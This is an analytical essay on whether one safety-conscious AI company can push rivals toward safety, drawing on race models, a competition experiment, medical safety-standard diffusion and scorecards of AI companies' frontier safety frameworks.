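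## The argument that one careful company pulls its rivals up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful about outsiders. He thinks recruits, customers and journalists notice how careful AI companies are, and that a careful company can use their attention to push its competitors to be safer. He calls this a "race to the top", and it is a large part of his case for founding a company to build a technology he considers dangerous.

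Amodei gives his latest account of the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay from November. He describes three channels:

- Other companies can adopt Anthropic's safety techniques once it publishes them.
- Responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals match the practices to compete for staff. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.
- Detailed public analyses of the risks help society to oversee the whole industry.

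His main evidence comes from recruiting. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. When candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

Amodei admits that a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it is ahead of them, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also doesn't claim that setting an example is enough. The same essay proposes a federal law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed, and his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warns that commercial incentives can also drive a race to the bottom.

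For the race to the top to make AI safer, several things have to be true:

1. A company can be careful and still succeed commercially.
2. Outsiders notice its care and reward it.
3. Rivals respond by matching it.
4. They match what it does as well as what it says.
5. They do so in time.
6. The gain exceeds the harm from a faster race.

If each of these six claims has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones above it are true, the whole argument has only about a 26% chance (0.8⁶). But most of the claims can also be partly true, and then the careful company does some good, though less than it hopes.

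### Whether care pays

Anthropic is evidence that a company can be careful and succeed. It has warned about catastrophic risks for years, and investors still valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

Dave Karpf has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He adds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them if they get in its way.

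A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be good. When a council starts inspecting kitchens, restaurants with clean kitchens benefit, and so do diners. But Karpf's objection limits what we can learn from Anthropic's success. If the company has mostly chosen precautions that suited its business, we know only that those precautions are affordable.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), cited earlier as thezvi, says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. He also considers Anthropic's standard woefully inadequate, even though it is the "top" in the race to the top. If he is right, we can learn little from the company's success about whether adequate caution would pay.

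Recruits seem to prefer careful companies. As the open letter of July 2026 suggested, people who worry about AI tend to gather at Anthropic. But Amodei gives no figures for how often a rival changed its practice after losing a candidate. He also asks the candidates to pass on the message, and Mowshowitz worries that they may cite a practice partly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

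Suppose 20 engineers turn down Castlegate for Fernhill in a year. All of them mention that Fernhill's head of safety can halt a release, but only five would have chosen Castlegate if its head of safety had the same power. Castlegate would overestimate the recruiting value of the change fourfold. That mistake would make it safer for a while, and Mowshowitz agrees that the effects are usually good. But if Castlegate made the change and still lost 15 of the next 20 engineers, it might regret the change.

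### How rivals respond to a careful leader

A company that sees a rival being careful can copy it or use the opportunity to get ahead. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how the second response could end in a race to the bottom, where companies keep cutting their spending on safety until winning is barely worthwhile even for the winner.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied this choice in a game. The main analysis covers 338 players, who competed in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved her forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved her one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised her chance of a setback if she won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group. The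 game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with odds about 80% higher in the fullest analysis. They also tended to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

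A careful company that leads the field may therefore encourage its rivals to be careful too, but its lead may also make them less careful because they fear falling behind. The experiment is only suggestive, because the patterns came from an unplanned search and the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. An AI catastrophe would also hurt people who had not taken the risk.

### Real practice or a label

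Even a rival that wants to match the leader may copy only the appearance of its practice. Suppose Fernhill becomes known for checking every test machine before a test. Adopting the check would set a competitor back 5 units, counting staff and delay, while announcing a policy and changing nothing else would set it back 1. If outsiders see that the competitor lacks the practice, it loses 8 units in recruits and customers.

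Doing nothing costs the full 8, because anyone can see that the company has no policy. The label costs 1 plus 8 times the chance p that outsiders see through it, so real adoption is cheaper when:

5 < 1 + 8p, or p > (5 − 1) ÷ 8 = 0.5

| Chance that outsiders see through the label | Average cost of the label | Cost of real adoption | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 5 | label |
| 30% | 3.4 | 5 | label |
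| 50% | 5.0 | 5 | equal |
| 70% | 6.6 | 5 | real adoption |

Each of Amodei's three channels changes a different number in this example. If Fernhill publishes software that does most of the checking, and the cost of real adoption falls from 5 to 3, a 25% chance of detection is enough. A 25% chance is also enough if the loss in recruits and customers doubles from 8 to 16 instead. Better public information raises the chance of detection.

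Publishing only the text of its policy can backfire for Fernhill, because competitors can copy the text at almost no cost. When a label costs 0.2, actually adopting the policy is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is above 60%.

The chance of detecting a lapse is probably well below half for much of the safety work inside AI companies. Anyone can check whether a company has a policy on test machines, but Anthropic itself took about three months to learn that some of its machines were online. Embedded evaluators might raise the chance considerably. Karpf doubts this because he thinks the industry captures independent monitors that no government backs.

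The loss is also smaller for companies whose recruits and customers care little about safety, so the race to the top has the least effect on the companies that most need it. Such a rival might lose only 3 when outsiders see through its label. The label would then cost at most 4, less than the 5 for real adoption, so the rival would not adopt the practice even if detection were certain.

### Whether rivals respond in time

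Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published one. A practice that takes that long to spread may arrive too late. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Companies can respond faster when they are under pressure. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX reacted favourably within days, and the White House Accord called for something similar before the end of the month. But reacting favourably takes even less effort than adopting a label, and Anthropic's example was only one of several pressures on the companies at the time.

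### Why the least careful company matters most

Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If some of them become ten times safer, the total changes as follows:

| Companies with a 0.2% chance | Companies with a 2% chance | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9.6% |
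| 1 | 4 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0% |

If one company cuts its own risk by nine-tenths, the total risk falls by less than a fifth. After three have done so, the two that haven't changed account for nearly all the remaining risk, since they would produce a 4.0% risk by themselves. One reckless company can also cancel out the others' improvements. If four companies are at 0.2% and the fifth is at 10%, the total is 10.7%, which is higher than it would be with five ordinary companies. Competitive pressure makes companies safer on average, but the total risk depends heavily on the company it affects least.

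The risks may not be independent, because the companies use similar methods. In the extreme case, a single shared flaw has a 2% chance of making every company's models fail together. The total risk is then 2% even if one company protects itself, because the other four would still fail if the flaw took effect.

A single leader can be enough if it finds a safety technique that everyone can use. Suppose Fernhill discovers a cheap training method that halves the risk at any company that adopts it, and all five do. Each company's chance of a disaster falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance of at least one disaster falls from 9.6% to 4.9%. That is almost as large a reduction as if three of the companies had each cut their own risk to a tenth. But even the least careful company has to want the technique, either because it is cheap enough or because it is useful in other ways. A method that also makes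 models follow instructions better would spread easily, whereas one that delays every release by a month would not.

Amodei also hopes that carefully built AI will help defend against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If its defences worked against rivals' models, one company could protect everybody without changing how its rivals behave.

### When the leader can afford caution

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of AI races to work out when a competitor gains by being careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the best-known one. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI,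 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the top team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the top team chooses safety s, the second can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The second team then gets about s − Δ on average. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as:

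s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the lead grows to 0.5, the leader chooses complete safety.

The paper's formulas also give the overall chance of disaster when nobody knows in advance who will be ahead. Here capability varies between 0 and 1:

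| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any team's capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. Knowing rivals' capabilities also makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. However, in a later model from *Information Hazards in AI Races*, public knowledge of capabilities can make everyone better off when winning the race is less decisive.

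Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If so, a careful company with a big enough lead solves the problem alone, however careless its rivals are. If the models of companies in fourth and fifth place are also dangerous, the calculation with five companies is a better guide. The hacking incidents of 2026 favour the second view, because they took place at more than one company and involved models still in testing.

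In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a more recent paper, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the competitors as two states. Each must decide whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost all economically relevant areas, or to pause and make it safe. The researchers assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while one that wins after pausing has none. Racing against a paused rival also makes a state more likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, but if the winner loses control of its AI, both states lose C.

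Each state pauses if C is above a threshold that depends on the state's position and on what the other state does. The next table applies the paper's formulas to the case where the loser gets nothing. If one state is ahead and both make the same choice, the leader has an 88% chance of winning.

| Position | Pauses if its rival pauses and C is above | Pauses if its rival races and C is above |
|---|---|---|
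| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Ahead | 0 | 1.4 |
| Behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Suppose losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, so C is 2. The leading state pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and strongly wants to avoid an unsafe win. The rival keeps racing, and its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. But the chance of losing control falls from 15% to about 6%, because only a win by the rival is now dangerous.

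When two states are evenly matched, however, and C is 4, each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. A credible example from one side could then change what the other does, which is close to what Amodei hopes for. But the paper is a preprint, and some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company with quarterly revenue to protect may also weigh the risks differently from a state.

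In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that care only about profit and can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible when the more capable company gets ahead of that research. Suppose a company that develops at full speed adds 10% a year to its own profits and takes 6% a year off its rival's, and that safety research can keep up with development at half speed but no faster. Each company's profits then grow by 4% a year if both develop at full speed and by 2% if both go at half speed.

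If both companies slow down, each therefore gives up 2% a year, which is worthwhile only if it avoids a risk of disaster of at least 2% a year. If its rival never slows down, a company that does gives up half of its own 10%, which is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5% a year. When the risk is below 2%, the companies race. When it is above 5%, racing forever is no longer stable. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

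If its rival is close and safety research is not far behind, a leader may also pause to let the rival catch up, after which both keep to a safe pace. If safety research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. If companies can hide a new model until they release it, one that breaks the understanding can build a lead before its rival reacts. When both outcomes are stable, restraint can last only if the rival can react soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge made the race more dangerous, but the teams they modeled choose only once and can't respond to one another. Real AI companies can respond, so openness about unreleased models seems more likely to help than to hurt.

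### How much one company's restraint achieves

These models show when restraint is possible. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much restraint would achieve. He imagines three companies during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates AI engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies spend half their computing power on making models more capable. The takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

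| | Research share of the restrained companies | Research share of the others | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | 50% | 75% |
| One company holds back | 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | – | 6% |

When one company almost stops, its rivals slow down a little, but this reduces the risk by only 27% as much as a common rule would. A company that races counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds, and it fears losing the commercial prize. If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the company will therefore accept another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the companies would require if they decided together. If the chance is 25%, the month must remove about seven times as much.

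Gan's results also suggest that much of the danger could remain even if rivals copied a leader's safety work. If all three companies raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they race harder because each step now seems less dangerous, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Companies also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit.

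Gan chose the starting figures for illustration, so the 57% is not a forecast. The comparison between one company and a common rule is more informative, but it also depends on assumptions. If the prize is small enough relative to what every company earns anyway, rivals speed up when one company slows down modestly.

### Whether the gain outweighs a faster race

Amodei's central claim is that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. In the example with five companies, removing one leaves four with a 2% risk each and a total risk of 7.8%. Adding a fifth with a 0.2% risk raises the total to 7.9%. A new company that doesn't affect its rivals can only add risk, however careful it is, unless its products protect people from other companies' models.

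Its influence doesn't have to be large to make up for this. If it lowers each rival's chance from 2% to 1.95%, it breaks even, and if it lowers the chance to 1.5%, the total falls to 6.1%. But if the extra competition raises each rival's chance even slightly, to 2.1%, the total rises to 8.3%.

Two recent models suggest that extra competition pushes rivals to favor speed over safety. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which companies put more of their resources into speed as others join the race. In Gan's scenario, two companies would devote 11% of their computing power to research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Adding a third company raises these figures to 50% and 75%. However, both models treat the newcomer as just another competitor, while the argument for Anthropic depends on it behaving differently.

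Anthropic's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. If its engineers and investors had built an ordinary fifth company instead, the right comparison is between 9.6% and 7.9%, and Anthropic reduces the risk even if no rival copies it. If they had stayed out of the race, Anthropic can be justified only by its influence on other companies. If the engineers had stayed at OpenAI, where several of the founders used to work, they might have made that company safer, or they might have tried and failed. Amodei adds that staying out would leave the technology to others, including authoritarian states.

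Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could avoid some of the harm by not trying to lead. Amodei himself says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front, and Mowshowitz concludes that second place would be enough. A company in second place pushes the frontier forward less, and it can still publish techniques and hire people who care about safety. But the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that being a close second is dangerous. In that model, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead, so even a careful rival just behind it gives it a reason to cut precautions. A company that wants to pull others up without speeding them up would have to stay far enough back that the leader doesn't feel pressure to cut precautions, but close enough that its rivals still care which engineers it hires.

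## How safety practices spread, and how they are copied in name only

Companies copy each other for other reasons than winning recruits and customers. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other. They described three routes by which a practice spreads:

- pressure, when somebody the organisation depends on, such as a government, a funder or a large customer, wants the practice
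- imitation, when an organisation isn't sure what works and copies one that seems successful
- professional norms, when people who trained together and read the same journals take the practice from job to job

A hospital might introduce a hand-washing rule because inspectors will ask about it, because a famous hospital nearby has one, or because its new nurses learned the rule at college and would be embarrassed to skip it. DiMaggio and Powell thought that practices spreading in these ways could make organisations more alike without making them any better at their jobs.

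Organisations can copy a safety practice in name only through decoupling, which John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977. A decoupled organisation formally adopts a policy but doesn't change its daily work. For example, Castlegate would be decoupled if it announced that it checks every test machine but then assigned the engineers who could do the checks to write code instead.

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call a related problem isomorphic mimicry. They take the idea from biology, where a harmless snake can keep predators away by having the colours of a venomous one. Similarly, a government can keep its donors by passing a modern procurement law and opening an anti-corruption office, whether or not its officials can run a fair auction.

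Decoupling can be easy to fix. Castlegate has the engineers, so a new chief executive could put them back on the checks within a week. Suppose a smaller company, Marlow, copies the same policy but has never employed anyone who knows how to check a machine. Investors praise the policy, so Marlow sees no need to hire anyone who does, and five years later it still can't do the checks. Mimicry is harder to fix because Marlow already gets the rewards that might have pushed it to learn how to do the checks.

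### Monitoring standards for anaesthesia

American anaesthetists had a bad reputation in the early 1980s. A television documentary in 1982 warned that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage in anaesthesia accidents that year. Harvard Medical School's nine teaching hospitals shared a malpractice insurer, CRICO, which the Harvard institutions had set up themselves. Anaesthetists made up about 3% of the doctors CRICO covered but accounted for about 12% of its payouts.

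A small committee from the hospitals' anaesthesia departments reviewed the accidents and concluded that closer monitoring would have prevented most of them. In a typical case, a patient stopped getting enough air and nobody noticed in time. In 1985 the hospitals adopted the committee's standards, which were short and specific. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout the operation, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, keep an electrocardiogram running, and use an alarm that sounded if the breathing circuit disconnected.

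John Eichhorn, Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues published the standards in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in August 1986. That October the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted a similar set for the whole country. From 1990 it also required a pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger that measures oxygen in the blood.

Eichhorn counted the results in 1989. He looked only at fairly healthy patients and only at serious accidents that anaesthesia alone had caused.

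| | Patients | Serious accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the standards (1976 to mid-1985) | 757,000 | 10 | 5 |
| After the standards (to mid-1988) | 244,000 | 1 | 0 |

The accident rate fell by more than two-thirds, but there were so few accidents that the fall could be due to chance. About 24% of the patients came after the standards. If the standards had made no difference and the 11 accidents had occurred at random, the chance of at most one accident in the later group would have been about 21% (0.756¹¹ + 11 × 0.244 × 0.756¹⁰).

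National figures cover more cases but are no easier to interpret. Frederick Cheney and colleagues (2006) studied thousands of settled malpractice claims against American anaesthetists. Death or permanent brain damage accounted for 56% of claims in 1975 and 27% in 2000. But the decline had begun before the new monitors were common, and the researchers doubted that the monitors explained it. A Danish trial published in 1993 randomly assigned more than 20,000 patients to surgery with or without a pulse oximeter. Anaesthetists with the device noticed low oxygen far more often, but their patients did not have clearly fewer complications or deaths. The trial was much too small, though, to detect a change in deaths as rare as those at Harvard, where the rate had been about one in 150,000. Anaesthesia became much safer as the standards spread, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement the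 standards caused.

Insurance helped in at least two ways. First, an insurer that covered all nine hospitals had their claims in one place. Ten accidents in nine and a half years is about one per hospital every eight or nine years, too few for any single department to see a pattern. Second, CRICO later cut its premiums for anaesthetists, and some other insurers offered discounts to those who agreed to use the newer monitors. The risk of lawsuits added to the pressure, because a doctor who had ignored a national standard would find it harder to defend one.

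All three of DiMaggio and Powell's routes therefore favoured adoption. Insurers and courts supplied pressure, Harvard was a prestigious hospital group to imitate, and the professional society turned the standards into a norm. The standards were also hard to adopt in name only, because everyone in an operating theatre can see whether the anaesthetist is there and can hear the alarm. Anaesthetists had a selfish reason to want the monitors too, because the monitors made a frightening job less frightening. A check on an AI company's test machines has none of these advantages, and no insurer keeps records of accidents across all the companies.

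### Michigan, England and Ontario

Hospitals have also tried to copy successes on purpose, and these attempts show what can get lost. The best-known is England's "Matching Michigan", which ran from 2009 to 2011. It copied an American programme to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors put into large veins to give drugs to very ill patients. In the original programme, more than 100 intensive-care units in Michigan adopted five practices, including washing hands, cleaning the skin with a particular antiseptic and removing lines that patients no longer needed. The Canadian province of Ontario similarly pushed every hospital to use a safety checklist in surgery.

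| | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | infections per 1,000 days with a central line | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| England | the same | 3.7 | 1.48 |
| Ontario | deaths within 30 days of surgery | 0.71% | 0.65% |

England matched Michigan's final infection rate, but Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) report in *Explaining Matching Michigan* that the programme can't be credited with much of the improvement. The English units joined in four groups, one after another. If the programme had caused the improvement, rates in the groups still waiting should have stayed the same. Instead, each new group started at about the rate the previous one had reached by the end of its programme. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme didn't target, fell equally fast.

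The researchers spent about 910 hours watching 19 units, 17 of which had joined the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. It transformed one unit, strengthened existing efforts in five and changed little in the other 11. Each unit was supposed to form a safety team of doctors, nurses and senior executives, but in most units the team existed only in name or worked poorly, and one team met only by email. Staff were also supposed to go through a checklist while a doctor inserted the line. Eight of the 17 units understood this, and only two did it consistently.

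The care itself was mostly good, although this looks like decoupling. Staff in all 19 units, including the two that hadn't joined, knew the recommended procedures and widely used them. The health department had made almost the same procedures official policy in 2007, and hospitals had been required to report some infections since 2001. One doctor said that the only new thing was wearing a hat. Many units complied only superficially with the programme because they had already adopted the practice. An outsider who counted safety teams and checklists would have underrated the units' care.

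Ontario's checklist came from a World Health Organization study that Haynes and colleagues published in 2009. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world began using the list, which requires surgical teams to stop and confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. From July 2010 Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced a checklist. Deaths fell slightly, but the drop could easily have been chance. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, a range that includes a modest benefit but not the near-halving in the original study.

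Researchers disagree about why the copies did less than the originals. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who helped to found the study of patient safety, wrote in an editorial on the Ontario results that the hospitals probably had not really used the checklist. A nurse can tick every box after the operation, and a hospital that must publish its compliance has a reason to allow this. The English observations make this explanation plausible, since visitors could tell little from a checklist on the wall about whether anyone followed it.

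A more mundane explanation is that the places that copied the programmes had less room to improve. English units started with less than half of Michigan's infection rate, and Ontario started with a lower death rate than the World Health Organization's hospitals ended with. In a typical month, almost two-thirds of the English units reported no infections, a result no programme could improve.

The original results may also have overstated the programme's effect, because Michigan had no comparison group and some of its improvement may have come from the same general trend that England's staggered design revealed. But the trend probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. In a later randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals that used the programme improved faster than the trend. Another study found that deaths in hospital fell more in 95 of the Michigan hospitals than in 364 others in the surrounding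 region, although the difference in deaths within 30 days was not significant.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues favour a social explanation. In Michigan, staff from all the units met every six months for workshops of up to two days and talked regularly by telephone in between. Doctors and nurses came to see infections as a problem their own profession could solve, and no unit wanted to be the worst. The English units never met again after their training, so most assumed their own practice was normal. A government agency ran the English programme, and many doctors took it for another order from above. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, England tried to get the result that professional norms had produced in Michigan, but used something that felt like pressure.

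The researchers admit that their explanation of the Michigan units' success is a theory devised afterwards, because nobody observed those units in the same way while their programme was running. A later programme in South Carolina gives the theory some support. At the fourteen hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme with coaching, deaths after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% between 2010 and 2013, while they rose slightly at the state's other hospitals. But hospitals that volunteer for a long programme and finish it are probably keener to improve than the rest, which may explain part of the difference.

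The programme transformed only one English unit, which had both a serious problem and someone determined to fix it. Staff were shocked to find that the unit's infection rate was high, and earlier attempts to lower it had failed. A young consultant (a senior doctor) asked experienced nurses to watch him insert lines and interrupt him if he broke a rule, so that junior doctors would accept the same treatment. The rate fell to zero. In several other units, local leaders used the national programme to get things they already wanted, such as equipment or the cooperation of a stubborn colleague, and one nurse called the programme "merely a hook". Copying seems to work best where someone local already wants the practice and lacks only the means or the authority.

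### How safety frameworks spread among AI companies

Frontier safety frameworks are the clearest case of copying among AI companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI follows |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind follows; days later, 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
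| Mid-2024 | Naver and Magic publish |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 publish, and xAI issues a draft |
| March 2025 | With Nvidia, the total reaches 12 |
| December 2025 | The total is still 12 |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 begins to require frameworks from large developers |

Imitation probably explains much of the spread of safety frameworks in the first eight months. No law required them, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's resembled Anthropic's in linking tests for dangerous capabilities to safeguards. But before the first international AI safety summit, in November 2023, the British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies.

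Government pressure explains the timing of the later frameworks much better than imitation does. The companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and half of the eventual 12 did so within weeks of that deadline. Meta was among them, so its 17-month lag behind Anthropic may reflect the date of the summit more than the time imitation takes. The spread then stopped. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies in its December edition, the same number METR counted in March. If companies had mainly been imitating each other, we would expect a few more to have joined in those nine months. Bengio and colleagues take the fact that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 as a sign that commitments had expanded, but much of that expansion came in a few weeks.

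Four more companies later joined the 16 that signed in Seoul, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Of the other two, IBM summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A public promise to governments, with no penalty for breaking it, therefore got 60% of the signers to publish. Companies that had made no such promise did worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, neither signed nor published. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the promise, because companies that already planned to write a framework had little to lose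 by signing.

Imitation and professional norms better explain what the frameworks contain. Many have the same structure and use similar terms for the same threats, such as help with biological weapons and automated hacking. METR has published example drafts for companies to adapt, and the same small community of researchers reads and criticises the results. But METR's count shows that companies copied some parts more than others.

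| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model's files from theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

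All 12 companies explain how they may change their frameworks, but only eight say when they would stop developing a model. METR records whether a framework includes each element but not how firm the commitment is, so even the eight may not have promised much. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the leading companies have also weakened their promises to pause.

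Laws have begun to replace voluntary commitments. California's SB 53 was the first law on frontier AI safety in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Anthropic endorsed the law and wrote a second framework to meet it, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than the company's existing voluntary policy. The law may therefore matter less for Anthropic, which started the practice of publishing frameworks, than for companies that would not have adopted it voluntarily.

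The law could also lead companies to write vaguer frameworks, because the state can seek a fine when a company violates its own framework. If Fernhill promises to check every test machine and misses one, it has violated its framework. The state would find it much harder to show that Castlegate, which promises to take "appropriate" precautions, had violated its own.

### What the scorecards measure

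Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared the 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if it doesn't mention the matter to 100% if it handles it as well as anyone could. A framework that only shows awareness of a problem gets 10%, and one with a structured approach but important gaps gets 50%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

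The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion. It is a good test of imitation because it includes only answers that at least one competitor has already put in writing.

| Part of the framework | Best company | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
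| Reducing risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding and checking who is responsible | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The overall scores run from Anthropic's 34% down to Cohere's 8%. A typical company could triple its score using practices that already exist. The gap is widest in the last part, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Anthropic scores 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, but the median company scores zero, and seven of the 12 score zero for internal audit. Companies could copy these arrangements from a bank as easily as from Anthropic, so lack of knowledge can hardly be the reason they haven't. They may be reluctant because a risk officer with real authority could stop a launch.

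On other points, companies have little to copy from each other. No company scores above 10% for looking for unforeseen kinds of risk. None reaches 25% for defining how much risk it will accept, and most use words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the frameworks. For its July edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, harm already done, governance and openness. The experts had evidence on 37 indicators, but each decided how much weight to give them. The institute averaged the grades into a score in which 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The next table compares the results with those of the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

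| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic's lead over the average of the other seven companies in both editions grew from 1.27 points to 1.45, when it should have shrunk if Anthropic were raising its rivals' standards. Only Meta improved. The two editions aren't perfectly comparable, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use and a new expert joined the panel, and seven months is a short time. But the scores don't show the companies at the bottom catching up. Four of the nine, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, still had no published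 framework.

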